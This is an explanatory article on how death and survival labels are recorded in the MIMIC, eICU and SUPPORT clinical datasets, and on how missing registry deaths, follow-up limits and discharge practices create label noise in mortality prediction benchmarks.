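# Outcome labels in clinical risk-prediction datasets: MIMIC, eICU and SUPPORT as benchmarks

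## The datasets and the prediction tasks built on them

Clinical risk prediction uses a patient's hospital records to estimate how likely the patient is to die or develop a particular complication within a stated time. Doctors did this with point scores long before they had machine learning. Le Gall, Lemeshow and Saulnier (1993), in *A new Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS II)*, built a well-known score from data on 13,152 patients in 137 intensive care units across 12 countries. Doctors calculate SAPS II from 17 variables, including age, type of admission and 12 physiological measurements, and convert it to a probability of dying in hospital.

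A machine-learning model does the same job, usually with many more variables. To fit one, researchers need the records of thousands of past patients and a recorded outcome for each, called the label. They fit the model to the labels of some patients, then test its predictions against the labels of others.

Most of this work uses data from intensive care units (ICUs), which treat people whose organs are failing or may soon fail. In *AmsterdamUMCdb*, Elbers (2026), an ICU physician in Amsterdam, calls the ICU a natural habitat for machine learning because staff there measure a great deal and many of the patients die. But the records are hard to obtain. Elbers suggests that hospitals may see their data as a source of revenue or prestige, and may fear that outsiders will find evidence of poor care. A very large literature therefore relies on a handful of public datasets.

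### MIMIC, eICU and SUPPORT

MIMIC stands for Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care. All its patients come from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) prepares the data for release. The third generation, MIMIC-III, holds the records of more than forty thousand people who stayed in the hospital's critical care units between 2001 and 2012. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016), in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, count 38,597 adults, with 49,785 hospital admissions and 53,423 ICU stays; the remaining patients are newborns. One person can enter the hospital several times, and can go in and out of the ICU during a single admission, so papers that count different things report different sizes for the same database. (Johnson and colleagues themselves call the 53,423 stays "admissions"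 at one point.)

The hospital switched its charting software from Philips CareVue to iMDsoft MetaVision during those years. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2016), in *MIMIC-III Clinical Database*, explain that they merged the records where they could, but kept fluid intake in separate tables because the two systems structured it so differently. Those tables include continuous drips of blood-pressure drugs, so anyone who defines shock by the use of such drugs has to write the definition twice, once for each system.

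MIMIC-IV continues the series with patients from 2008 to 2022. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes version 3.1, which has 94,458 ICU stays by 65,366 people, all charted in MetaVision, and hospital-wide records for a much larger group who never needed intensive care. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both cover patients in Boston, and their dates overlap from 2008 to 2012. A model fitted on MIMIC-III and tested on MIMIC-IV is therefore tested in the same city, possibly on some of the same patients. In November 2022 the laboratory withdrew the records of 15,748 patients from MIMIC-IV to keep as a private test set, although anyone who had downloaded version 2.0 already had them.

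The eICU Collaborative Research Database comes from a service sold by Philips Healthcare, in which remote staff monitor ICU patients by computer and advise the team at the bedside. Philips archives the data from this service. With the MIT laboratory, it drew a random sample of archived patients discharged in 2014 and 2015, in proportion to each hospital's share of patients. The database contains 200,859 ICU stays by 139,367 patients at 208 American hospitals, according to Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018) in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database, a freely available multi-center database*.

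Only 152 of the 208 eICU hospitals have any drug infusions on record, and results of bacterial cultures are missing for many hospitals because staff had to type them in by hand. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *eICU Collaborative Research Database*, warn that if a unit had no electronic link for a type of data, the database contains none of that data from the unit, even if staff took the measurements. A missing drug record can therefore mean either that nobody gave the drug or that the hospital never sent the information.

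SUPPORT, the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments, is older and began as a research study instead of an export from hospital software. Its staff interviewed patients, relatives and physicians and read charts at five American medical centres. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *SUPPORT2* (2023) covers 9,105 seriously ill adults in nine disease categories, including lung cancer, liver disease, coma and congestive heart failure. The first 4,301 joined between June 1989 and June 1991. The other 4,804 joined between January 1992 and January 1994, during a controlled trial in which the investigators gave some physicians forecasts of their patients' survival. Some of the deaths and survivals in the dataset therefore followed decisions by physicians who had already seen a forecast.

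Two European databases often appear alongside these. Faltys, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) released HiRID in *HiRID, a high time-resolution ICU dataset*. It covers almost 34,000 ICU admissions in Bern from 2008 to 2016, with most bedside measurements recorded every two minutes. AmsterdamUMCdb comes from the university hospital in Amsterdam and has been public since 2020.

Of these datasets, only AmsterdamUMCdb has a new version in 2026. Elbers describes an edition named Van Gogh, which covers 78,000 admissions of 65,000 patients between 2003 and 2023, and says a final release is planned for this year. In November 2026, PhysioNet (2026), the MIT-based website that distributes MIMIC, eICU and HiRID, still listed version 3.1 as the current MIMIC-IV. eICU has stayed at version 2.0 since 2019.

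*Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care Brazil (MIMIC-BR)* (Steil, Brandão Lima Vanhoz and colleagues, 2026), published in May 2026, describes a new dataset of 30,599 adults from Einstein Hospital Israelita, all with at least one ICU admission. Its table of in-hospital deaths has 46 rows, which would mean that about 0.15% of the patients died, compared with 11.5% of adult admissions in MIMIC-III. No difference in patients or care plausibly explains such a gap, so most of the deaths are probably missing from the table. A researcher who used the table as the outcome label would mark nearly every patient as a survivor.

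### Who may use the data

Anyone can download SUPPORT with a few lines of Python code. MIMIC and eICU require an application. The researcher opens a PhysioNet account, completes a course on research with human subjects and signs an agreement not to try to identify patients. In 2016 approval took at least a week. In June 2026 PhysioNet's *Latest News* (2026) told applicants to expect significant delays because of staffing changes.

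Since July 2025 PhysioNet has also blocked users in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba, North Korea and Venezuela from certain datasets, to comply with an American rule on bulk personal data. The agreement forbids passing records to third parties. In September 2025 PhysioNet told users that this includes sending records to online language models, and recommended that researchers run such models on their own machines. The teams that contributed HiRID and MIMIC-BR review each proposed study, and AmsterdamUMCdb requires the signature of a practising ICU physician.

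These conditions are light for medical data, and they largely explain why the datasets became benchmarks, meaning common tests on which researchers compare their models. When MIMIC-III appeared, Johnson and colleagues described it as the only freely accessible critical care database of its kind. They published code for standard severity scores alongside it, universities taught courses on it, and newcomers could check a published result without negotiating with a hospital. Use has kept growing. More than 15,000 publications cited PhysioNet in 2025, according to ICT&health's *How PhysioNet helped transform global health research*, though that figure covers all of the site's several hundred datasets.

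Even with shared raw data, researchers had no common test. Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2021) point out in *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark* that each paper on MIMIC-IV or eICU tends to use its own task and its own way of preparing the data. Two papers can therefore both report results "on MIMIC" that are based on different patients, variables and labels.

### One patient, from chart to label

An invented patient shows where those choices come in. Mrs Hale, aged 71, enters the ICU in Boston with pneumonia. At 2 p.m. a nurse confirms a heart rate of 118 on the screen. In MIMIC-IV this becomes one row in a table of charted events, with her patient and ICU stay numbers, the time, a code for what was measured and the value 118. A separate dictionary table translates the code into "heart rate". To protect her identity, the laboratory has shifted all her dates by the same random number of days, so she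 might appear to have fallen ill in 2151, but the intervals between events are unchanged.

A stay produces thousands of such rows, but most models need a list of fixed length. The researcher therefore picks a window, often the first 24 hours in the ICU, and reduces each variable to one or two numbers. Mrs Hale's list, called her feature vector, might be (71, 118, 84, 1.9, ...), giving her age, highest heart rate, lowest systolic blood pressure, creatinine (a blood test of kidney function) and other values. Using the recorded ages unchecked can cause errors, because MIMIC-III disguises any age over 89 by making it more than 300 years, while MIMIC-IV enters 91. The researcher must also decide how to handle missing values. For SUPPORT, the usual advice is to fill in a normal result, such as 3.5 for a missing albumin test.

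Suppose the researcher wants to predict death within 90 days of ICU admission. Mrs Hale leaves hospital alive on day 9 and dies at her daughter's home on day 49. Because she died outside the hospital, her date of death has to come from a state death record, which the laboratory matches to her by name, date of birth and social security number. If a clerk misspelled her surname and the match fails, her date of death is blank. The researcher's code treats a blank as survival, so her observed label is 0 although her true outcome is 1.

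This kind of disagreement between the observed label and the true outcome is label noise. Choosing a poor outcome to predict is a different problem. If the researcher had chosen in-hospital mortality, meaning death before discharge from that hospital stay, Mrs Hale's label would also be 0, but it would be correct.

The noise rate depends on the denominator. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a disease that affects 10% of patients and a test that misses 10% of cases. If the outcome is death instead, 100 of 1,000 patients die and 10 of those deaths go unrecorded. The noise rate is then 1% among all patients and 10% among those who died. The overall rate sounds negligible even though the labels are missing a tenth of the events that the model should learn to predict. Nobody can tell which 10 of the 910 recorded survivors are dead.

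Label noise is class-conditional if every death is equally likely to be missed, because the error rate then depends only on the true outcome. It is instance-dependent if the rate also depends on the patient's characteristics, for instance if deaths are easier to miss among patients who live in another state.

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the outcome, which in that example is the 10% who die. It varies a good deal within a single database. In MIMIC-III, Johnson and colleagues found that 4.6% of admissions to the cardiac surgery recovery unit and 14.5% of admissions to the medical ICU ended in death in hospital. Low prevalence makes accuracy a poor measure, since a model that predicts survival for every adult in MIMIC-III is right 88.5% of the time.

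Researchers sometimes change the prevalence. Nagaraj and colleagues describe their SAPS II data as 7,797 patients, of whom 12.8% died, but their results list 20,334 rows, which is more than the number of patients in the original study. Judging by their other figures, about half of those rows are deaths. They most likely resampled the data until deaths and survivals were equal. This is common in training, but it makes the test population unlike that of any ICU.

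To avoid the problem with accuracy, most papers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. SAPS II scored 0.86 on the patients that Le Gall and colleagues set aside for testing.

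A test on five patients shows how the AUROC is calculated and how a wrong label changes it. Suppose the model predicts a 25% risk of death for Mrs Hale and 60% for another patient, both of whom die, and 40%, 15% and 5% for three survivors. There are six ways to pair a death with a survivor, and the model ranks all of them correctly except Mrs Hale and the survivor at 40%, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If the match with the death record fails for Mrs Hale, she counts as a survivor. The patient at 60% is then the only recorded death and ranks above all four others, so the AUROC rises to 1. If the other patient's death is missing instead, Mrs Hale is the only recorded death and ranks above two of the four others, so the AUROC falls to 0.5. The predictions are the same in all three cases. With thousands of patients, one wrong label hardly changes the AUROC, but many can move it in either direction,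 depending on which patients are mislabelled.

Survival times can also be censored, meaning that follow-up ends before the outcome occurs. Suppose Mrs Hale had died 14 months after discharge. MIMIC-IV omits any death more than a year after a patient's last discharge, again to protect identity, so her date of death would be blank by design. A researcher could conclude only that she survived for at least a year.

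### The usual tasks

The prediction tasks on these datasets fall into a few types, and each type gives Mrs Hale, who died on day 49, a different label.

| Task | What the label records | Mrs Hale's true value |
|---|---|---|
| In-hospital mortality | Whether the patient died before discharge | No |
| Death within a fixed time | Whether the patient died within, say, 30 or 90 days | No at 30 days, yes at 90 |
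| Onset of shock, sepsis or respiratory failure | Whether the condition begins in the next few hours | Depends on the definition |
| Survival time | Days until death, or until follow-up ended | 49 days |

In-hospital mortality is the simplest outcome, because the death occurs in the hospital that keeps the record. It was also the outcome for SAPS II. Its weakness is that the timing of discharge depends on more than health, so a hospital that moves dying patients to a hospice sooner will record fewer deaths. Counting deaths within a fixed period removes that dependence, but it requires finding out what happened to patients after they left the hospital. SUPPORT's investigators were interested in survival at two and six months.

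In onset tasks, the model makes a new prediction every few minutes or hours during the stay, so that staff can be warned in time to act. A group in Bern and Zürich created HiRID to predict circulatory failure in this way. Clinicians rarely chart when such a condition began. In eICU, they pick diagnoses from a list, and the most common is acute respiratory failure, in 11% of patients. But the time on the entry is when someone filled in the form, which may be hours after the patient's lungs failed. Researchers therefore usually compute the onset by applying a rule to the measurements and treatments in the chart, and the result depends on which rule they use.

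A dataset's name can also mislead about its task. Nagaraj and colleagues use two datasets to predict whether patients with cardiogenic shock, in which the heart fails to pump enough blood to the organs, will die in the ICU. One has 15,254 rows from MIMIC-III and the other 3,456 from eICU, and the variables come from the 24 hours before the shock began. They introduce both as data for predicting cardiogenic shock, but a model's score on them doesn't measure how well it predicts the onset of shock.

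The survival-time label records a number of days and whether the patient died at the end of them or was censored, meaning that follow-up ended without a recorded death. Analysts can then use censored patients instead of discarding them, but the method assumes that these patients were alive when follow-up ended. If the match with the state record fails for Mrs Hale in MIMIC-IV, a researcher who follows this convention will record her as alive a year after discharge, with a survival time of at least 374 days instead of 49.

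## How deaths are recorded in MIMIC and eICU

The MIT laboratory identified deaths after discharge from a federal file for MIMIC-III and from a state registry for MIMIC-IV. eICU has no information about these deaths. A label such as "died within a year" therefore contains different errors in MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, and it can't be computed reliably in eICU.

### The death fields in MIMIC-III

MIMIC-III records deaths in six fields across two tables. The admissions table has one row for each of 58,976 hospital admissions, and the patients table has one row for each of 46,520 people.

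| Field | Table | Content |
|---|---|---|
| HOSPITAL_EXPIRE_FLAG | Admissions | 1 if the patient died during that admission, otherwise 0 |
| DEATHTIME | Admissions | Date and time of a death in hospital |
| DOD_HOSP | Patients | Date of death in the hospital's database |
| DOD_SSN | Patients | Date of death in the federal file |
| DOD | Patients | DOD_HOSP if there is one, otherwise DOD_SSN |
| EXPIRE_FLAG | Patients | 1 if DOD contains a date |

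HOSPITAL_EXPIRE_FLAG and EXPIRE_FLAG are easy to confuse. HOSPITAL_EXPIRE_FLAG records whether the patient died during a particular admission, while EXPIRE_FLAG, according to the MIMIC documentation, covers deaths from both sources, so it is 1 even if the patient died long after going home. Mrs Hale, who left hospital alive on day 9 and died on day 49, should have a 0 in HOSPITAL_EXPIRE_FLAG and a 1 in EXPIRE_FLAG. If she had also spent a week in hospital two years earlier, a researcher who joined the two tables and used EXPIRE_FLAG as the label would count that admission as a death too. Johnson and colleagues report in their release notes that the hospital flag was in the wrong table until version 1.2, released in November 2015.

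DEATHTIME is almost always the same as the time of discharge, and some of the exceptions are typing errors, according to the MIMIC documentation. The documentation also describes cases where a patient dies and becomes an organ donor, and the hospital opens a new account. This account appears in the database as a separate admission with a very short or even negative length. It often has the same time of death as the real admission, so one death produces two positive labels unless the researcher removes the extra admission.

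The first release contained a more serious error, which set the date of death to the date of birth. For a patient of 71, that puts the death about 26,000 days before admission. Code that counts a death whenever the interval from admission to death is under 90 days would mark her as dead, because the interval is negative. Code that requires an interval between 0 and 90 days would mark her as a survivor, even if she died on day 49. Johnson and colleagues corrected the dates in version 1.1, on 24 September 2015, 30 days after version 1.0 came out. They don't report how many patients the error affected. They had released version 1.0 without much publicity so that they could test it, and few published results are likely to depend on it.

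### Ninety days or four years of follow-up

The dates in DOD_SSN come from the Death Master File, a list of deaths kept by the US Social Security Administration. The MIMIC documentation gives a follow-up limit of 90 days for patients charted in MetaVision and four years for those charted in CareVue. It doesn't give the starting point, but follow-up presumably starts at hospital discharge. The hospital changed from CareVue to MetaVision around 2008, so later patients have shorter follow-up.

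This can make a one-year mortality label wrong. If two patients with the same illness, one recorded in CareVue and the other in MetaVision, both die 200 days after discharge, the CareVue patient has a date of death and is labeled 1, but the MetaVision patient's date is blank, so she is labeled 0. Her date is missing because she died after the limit, not because of a mistyped name or a failed match.

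*Risk Factors for Long-term Mortality and Patterns of End-of-Life Care* suggests how many deaths fall into this gap. It covers 87,581 people on Medicare, the American public insurance that mainly serves those over 65, who survived sepsis and went home with nursing support. Within a year of discharge, 27.9% of them had died, half of them on day 119 or later. Out of 1,000 such patients, 279 die within the year, about 140 or more of them after day 90. If MetaVision's 90-day limit applied to these patients, the recorded one-year mortality would be below 14%. The noise rate would be at least 14% among all patients and more than 50% among those who died.

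MIMIC-III's patients are more varied, and many are younger, so fewer of them will die in the months after discharge. A one-year label also includes deaths in hospital, which the database records for both CareVue and MetaVision patients. The proportion of missing deaths is therefore probably smaller than in this example, though still large enough to distort a comparison between the two groups.

The resulting label noise is instance-dependent because the error rate varies with the software the ICU used. A model can often distinguish the two groups of patients because traces of the separate tables for fluids and drips remain in the features. It can then learn to predict lower risk for MetaVision patients, and it will score well for doing so because the test labels contain the same error.

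Researchers can avoid the problem by predicting death within 90 days of ICU admission, or within a shorter period. They can also use the DBSOURCE column to restrict a one-year study to CareVue patients. In a survival analysis, they should censor at 90 days any MetaVision patient who has no date of death. If they instead assume four years of follow-up for everyone, MetaVision patients will appear to almost stop dying after the third month.

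### The single date of death in MIMIC-IV

The *patients* table in MIMIC-IV has one column for the date of death. It combines hospital records with state records from the Massachusetts State Registry of Vital Records and Statistics, and uses the hospital's date if both exist. Johnson and colleagues collected the state records two years after the last discharge in the database to allow time for late reports.

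The database omits only deaths more than a year after the last discharge, so every patient has enough follow-up for a one-year label. Over longer periods, whether a death is recorded depends partly on readmission, because the year runs from the last discharge rather than the admission under study. Suppose two women leave hospital on the same day and both die 18 months later. One is never readmitted, so her follow-up ends at month 12 and her date of death is blank. The other is readmitted for a few days in month 10, so her follow-up runs to month 22 and her date of death is recorded. A two-year mortality label would count only the readmitted woman as dead. A model fitted to such labels would exaggerate the danger of illnesses that bring people back to hospital.

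A Massachusetts registry may also lack patients who died in other states or abroad. Their blanks look exactly like those of survivors.

The state records were first included in version 2.0, released in June 2022. According to Johnson and colleagues, they raised the number of ICU patients with a date of death from 8,223 to 23,844. About two thirds of the deaths in version 2.0 had been blank in version 1.0. This did not affect in-hospital mortality, but anyone who had measured one-year mortality by treating a blank as survival had missed most of the deaths.

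One user seems to have run into this problem. In *Low 1-Year Mortality*, a question on the MIMIC developers' forum, georgeasrian reported that only about 5% of patients with a hip fracture had died within a year of admission, where at least 25% would be typical. The only person who replied suggested that the data came from version 1.0. The user never confirmed this, but the explanation fits. If 25% is right for these patients, about four in five deaths were missing. Long-term mortality results from MIMIC-IV are hard to interpret unless the paper states which version it used.

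### Discharge status in eICU

eICU has two fields for survival, one for when the patient leaves the ICU and one for when the patient leaves the hospital. In eICU's *patient*, the documentation of the table that contains them, each field can be "Alive", "Expired" or empty. Two more fields give the place the patient went to, such as home, a nursing home or another hospital. The table also gives the discharge time in minutes from ICU admission, so a researcher can work out when a death in hospital occurred. It has no field for a death after discharge. If a patient goes home on day 9, eICU contains nothing about days 10 to 30, and a 30-day mortality label requires a guess.

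Later admissions fill little of this gap. Each patient has an identifier that links separate hospital stays, but according to the documentation, there is no systematic way to order a patient's stays within one year. A stay that ended in death must have been the last, but a researcher still can't tell whether it began a week or ten months after the others.

Each row in the table describes one ICU stay. The documentation gives an example of a patient who returned to the ICU three and a half days after entering the hospital. If such a patient left the ICU again and died on an ordinary ward, both rows should list the ICU status as "Alive" and the hospital status as "Expired". The patient would then contribute two negative labels if the outcome is ICU death, or two positive labels if it is in-hospital death. Keeping one ICU stay per patient avoids this double counting.

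Empty fields require another decision. A researcher can drop those patients, or treat them as survivors and accept that some of them probably died.

The table below compares what the databases record about a patient who leaves hospital alive, never returns and dies later. It assumes that every match with an outside register succeeds.

| Time of death after discharge | MIMIC-III, CareVue | MIMIC-III, MetaVision | MIMIC-IV, version 2.0 or later | eICU |
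|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days | Date | Date | Date | Nothing |
| 200 days | Date | Blank | Date | Nothing |
| 500 days | Date | Blank | Blank | Nothing |

### How complete the Death Master File is

Many matches fail because the Death Master File doesn't contain every death. The Social Security Administration learns of deaths from relatives, funeral directors, banks, the postal service and other public bodies. *Early mortality experience in a large military cohort* notes that relatives have less reason to report a death if the person didn't qualify for benefits, which requires ten years of work in the United States. The deaths of younger and foreign-born people are therefore more likely to be missing from the file.

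The Death Master File nonetheless covered earlier deaths well. *Early mortality experience in a large military cohort* cites earlier research that put the file's sensitivity, the share of real deaths it contains, between 83% and 95% overall and between 93% and 96% for people aged 65 and over. In *Accuracy and completeness of mortality data in the Department of Veterans Affairs*, a sample of 2,998 veterans from 1999 to 2002 included 292 deaths confirmed by the National Death Index, a separate national register, and the Death Master File contained 272 (93%) of them. *CenSoc* puts the file's coverage above 95% for deaths between 1975 and 2005, with a steep drop outside those years. MIMIC-III's admissions begin in June 2001, so its first four and a half years fall within the period of high coverage.

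In November 2011 the Social Security Administration stopped publishing deaths that it knew about only from state records. It also removed about 4.2 million existing records from the public file (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026, *Concordance of Death Information Between Two Health Systems Serving the Same Region*). Copies of the file made after the change are therefore also missing many earlier deaths.

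Levin, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Alive or dead*, measured the effect on 97,069 hospital patients between January 2007 and March 2016. They split the patients by whether they left hospital before or after 1 November 2011, then searched for each one in the Death Master File, either by social security number or by date of birth combined with the sound of the name. They checked the results against the hospital's own record for deaths in hospital and state records for other deaths.

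| Deaths | Sensitivity, discharge before November 2011 | Sensitivity, discharge after |
|---|---|---|
| In hospital | 88.9% | 14.8% |
| Outside hospital | 71.4% | 28.9% |
| In New York state records | 74.6% | 26.6% |
| In New Jersey state records | 62.6% | 10.8% |

The public Social Security file's sensitivity for deaths in hospital matters little for MIMIC-III, which takes those deaths from the hospital. But these deaths are the clearest test of the file, because there is hardly any doubt that the patients died. Sensitivity also fell furthest for them. Wang and colleagues offer a likely reason in their account of Texas, where hospitals report deaths to the state, because the public file lost state-reported records. When a person dies at home, a relative or funeral director may tell the Social Security Administration directly, and the death can still appear in the file.

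For patients who left hospital after the change, Levin and colleagues calculated a one-year survival of 95.8% from the Death Master File and 86.1% from New York's records, which is a mortality of 4.2% and 13.9% respectively. The gap is about what we would expect from the file's sensitivity of 28.9%. If the true mortality is m, the sensitivity is s and the file contains no false deaths, the recorded mortality is m × s and the overall noise rate is m × (1 − s). With 13.9% for m and 28.9% for s, the recorded mortality is 4.0%. The noise rate is about 10% among all patients and 71% among those who died.

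The loss of death records also differs between states. In *Evaluation of Mortality Data From the Social Security Administration Death Master File*, Navar, Peterson and colleagues (2019) studied 667,516 insured adults with arterial disease who had seen a doctor in 2012 or 2013. They calculated the death rate in each of 41 states. In states where the rate was stable over time, it ranged from 0.06 to 1.30 deaths per 100 patients per year among those with commercial insurance, and from 0.83 to 6.07 among those on Medicare.

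A twentyfold difference between states in the death rate among people with the same disease isn't credible. The rates also did not correlate significantly with official state death rates, although those cover the whole population, not just people with arterial disease. Navar and colleagues had no independent list of which patients had died, so they couldn't calculate sensitivity for Massachusetts or any other state. Their results still show that Levin and colleagues' figures for New York and New Jersey may not apply to Boston.

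Wang and colleagues compared the Death Master File with the records of two health systems that serve the same region of Texas. Of the 904,581 people who had been patients of both systems between January 2007 and July 2020, 19,691 were dead according to at least one of the three sources. Only 209 of these deaths appeared in all three. One health system was the only source for 10,697 deaths, and the Death Master File was the only source for 3,972. This is partly because patients move. Of the deaths that health system recorded and the other did not, 41% were of people who had stopped visiting the other at least a year before their last contact with the first. A hospital mostly learns about the deaths of its current patients, which is a good reason not to rely on DOD_HOSP for patients who have been discharged.

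The study also reports a kappa of −0.312. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so a negative value would mean that the sources agreed less often than expected by chance. Wang and colleagues attribute the negative value to the rarity of death in the data, but a calculation error is a simpler explanation. They seem to have compared how often all three sources agreed with how often two would agree by chance. Their published counts give a kappa of about 0.18, which is weak agreement but better than chance.

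More unusually, Wang and colleagues also looked for living people who had been recorded as dead. Of the 5,295 people listed as dead in the Death Master File, 449 (8.5%) had a hospital visit more than a year after their recorded date of death. The figure was 1.2% for the larger health system's own records. Some of these cases may be errors in the visit records, and others may be false matches between people with similar names. A register can therefore list survivors as dead as well as miss deaths. The dates of death were more reliable. Of the 1,280 deaths recorded by both the larger health system and the file, only 45 had dates that differed by a month or more.

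None of these studies examined MIMIC-III itself, so its error rate has to be estimated from theirs. MIMIC-III admissions run from 1 June 2001 to 10 October 2012, and only about the last 11 months come after the change in the file. Wang and colleagues' data cover 2007 to 2020 without separate results for the years before the change, and Navar and colleagues' patients overlap with MIMIC-III only in 2012. Levin and colleagues' earlier group is the closest match, with a sensitivity of 71.4% for deaths outside hospital. For patients from the early 2000s, the figures of 93% and above may be more accurate.

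The effect of the change depends largely on when the laboratory obtained its copy of the file, which Johnson and colleagues don't report. The timing is clearer for MIMIC-II, the previous generation of the database. MIMIC's *Changelog* lists the first match with Social Security records in version 2.5, and version 2.6 followed in April 2011, before the change. Clifford, Scott and Villarroel (2012) add in *User Guide and Documentation for the MIMIC II Database* that deaths may be missing for patients who left the United States.

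For MIMIC-III, the laboratory must have searched the Social Security Administration's death records again, at least for its newer patients. If patients admitted in October 2012 have 90 days of follow-up, the laboratory's copy of those records dates from January 2013 or later and lacks the ones the agency removed. The CareVue patients would have avoided most of that loss only if the laboratory kept the matches it had made for MIMIC-II. A cautious estimate is that between 5% and 30% of deaths after discharge are missing for most of MIMIC-III's years, and perhaps 70% for the last 11 months.

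### Discharge to hospice and transfer

In-hospital mortality avoids all of these problems because the hospital itself records the death. Levin and colleagues used such deaths as their reference standard. There is little reason to doubt the label, apart from typing errors, duplicate accounts for organ donors and empty fields.

It is a weaker guide to prognosis, because it also depends on when patients leave and where they go. Suppose Mrs Hale's doctors conclude on day 9 that she won't recover, and she moves to a hospice, where she dies on day 11. Her in-hospital label is 0, and so is that of a patient who transfers to another hospital and dies there the same evening. A model that gave Mrs Hale a 90% risk of death recognised her condition correctly, yet the test counts her as a survivor whom the model ranked too high. (The timing of deaths inside the ICU also depends on decisions, above all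 the decision to withdraw treatment.)

Law, Bosch and colleagues (2024), in *In-Hospital vs 30-Day Sepsis Mortality*, examined Medicare records of 2,551,743 patients aged 66 or over who entered an ICU with sepsis between 2011 and 2019. About 27% died in hospital, but 39% died within 30 days of admission. Of the deaths within 30 days, two thirds occurred in the hospital, a sixth in hospice care and a sixth elsewhere, such as at home or in a nursing facility. An in-hospital mortality label would have been 0 for a third of the patients who died within 30 days.

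The share of deaths that occur in hospital varies between hospitals. Law and colleagues compared safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor and underinsured patients, with other hospitals. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the odds of dying in hospital were 9% higher at safety-net hospitals, but the odds of dying within 30 days were nearly the same. Safety-net hospitals sent fewer patients to hospices, so more of their patients died in hospital. The difference was small, but it affected which hospitals were rated worse than average. Of the 666 safety-net hospitals, 174 were significantly worse than average on in-hospital mortality, but 88 of those were not significantly worse on 30-day mortality.

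Reineck, Pike and colleagues (2014), in *Hospital factors associated with discharge bias in ICU performance measurement*, found the same problem among ICU patients in general. They studied 43,830 adults at 134 Pennsylvania hospitals in 2008, a year that MIMIC-III also covers. The average hospital had a risk-adjusted mortality of 9.6% in hospital and 12.7% at 30 days. The difference, which they call discharge bias, ranged from −1.3 to 6.6 percentage points and was smaller in large hospitals. It can be negative because some patients die in hospital after day 30.

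Variation in discharge practice affects eICU more than MIMIC. MIMIC's patients all come from one hospital, so the same practices apply to everyone treated at a given time. eICU combines 208 hospitals, and two patients with the same prognosis can have different labels because one hospital arranges hospice care sooner. The predictions of a model fitted on eICU partly reflect these differences. When researchers test a model trained on MIMIC on eICU, some of the change in its score may come from discharge practice rather than from differences in how patients' illnesses develop.

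Discharge practices also change over time. *Trends in Discharge to Hospice After Critical Illness Among US Medicare Beneficiaries* (Law, Bosch and colleagues, 2026) followed 10.6 million Medicare patients who entered an ICU between 2011 and 2023. According to HealthDay's *2011 to 2023 saw rise in discharges to hospice after ICU admission* (2026), the share discharged to hospice rose from 5.6% to 6.8%, while in-hospital mortality fell from 16.0% to 15.0% and 30-day mortality from 23.9% to 22.0%. For every 100 deaths within 30 days, the median hospital discharged 19 patients to hospice at the start of the period and 27 at the end. MIMIC-IV includes patients up to 2022, so an in-hospital label probably misses a larger share of early deaths among its recent patients than among MIMIC-III's.

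In MIMIC-III, 30-day mortality depends on an outside register that misses some deaths, so a researcher has to weigh those omissions against the deaths that an in-hospital label misses. Reineck and colleagues' averages correspond to 96 deaths in hospital and 127 within 30 days for every 1,000 patients, so at least 31 of the early deaths happen elsewhere. An in-hospital label misses all 31. A 30-day label built from hospital records and the Death Master File would miss about 9 of them at the sensitivity that Levin and colleagues found before November 2011, and about 22 at the lower sensitivity they found afterward. Even after that date, adding the file therefore brings the label closer to 30-day mortality than hospital records alone do.

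## How outcomes were recorded in SUPPORT

SUPPORT began as a research study, so its staff decided in advance which outcomes to measure and when, and they kept track of patients after they left hospital. Its death labels are therefore probably more reliable than those in MIMIC-III. Most problems with SUPPORT come from how researchers turn its outcomes into prediction tasks, and from columns in the file that partly reveal the outcome.

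### How the study followed its patients

The study enrolled every eligible patient at its five centres. The public file has eight disease groups rather than the original nine because it combines acute respiratory failure with multiple organ failure caused by sepsis. Among the 8,873 patients with complete data on ten basic predictors, *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) counts 4,743 with acute conditions (organ failure, respiratory failure or coma) and 4,130 with chronic conditions such as heart failure and cancer.

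Most of the clinical measurements were taken on the patient's third day in the study, which could be well into a hospital stay. *KESurv* (2026) tests a new survival model on 8,873 of the patients and gives the shortest follow-up as 3 days. The data therefore seem to include nobody who died before the day-3 measurements, so a model fitted to them predicts survival only for people who lived that long.

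The investigators wanted these measurements for their own forecasting model. In *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model*, Knaus, Harrell and colleagues (1995) fitted it to the 4,301 patients of the first phase, using diagnosis, age, days in hospital before study entry, cancer, neurological function and 11 physiological measures. It predicted survival to 180 days with an AUROC of 0.79, and 0.78 when they tested it on 4,028 patients from the second phase. They also interviewed physicians on day 3 for their own estimates. The physicians ranked patients as well as the model did, and combining the two gave an AUROC of 0.82.

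In the second-phase trial, some physicians received the model's forecasts, and a nurse helped patients and families plan care. The forecasts could have affected the labels by changing treatment and therefore who survived, but they probably had little effect, since the trial's report, *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized* (1995), found no improvement in care or patient outcomes.

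Staff followed each patient for six months. They then searched the National Death Index for patients who were still alive then or whom they had lost track of, and found deaths through 1997 (archive record by Knaus and Lynn, 2020, *Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatment*). The study of veterans judged the Death Master File against the same index.

The public file that machine-learning researchers use records deaths only up to 31 December 1994, according to the variable list from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which hosts the data. The longest follow-up time, 2,029 days, matches the period from the first day of enrolment, 12 June 1989, to the end of 1994, counting both days. A patient who died in 1996 is therefore recorded as alive.

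### The outcomes in the public file

| Column | Content |
|---|---|
| hospdead | Whether the patient died in hospital |
| death | Whether the patient died by 31 December 1994 |
| d.time | Days of follow-up, ending with death or the end of 1994 |
| sfdm2 | Disability two months after study entry, on a five-level scale |

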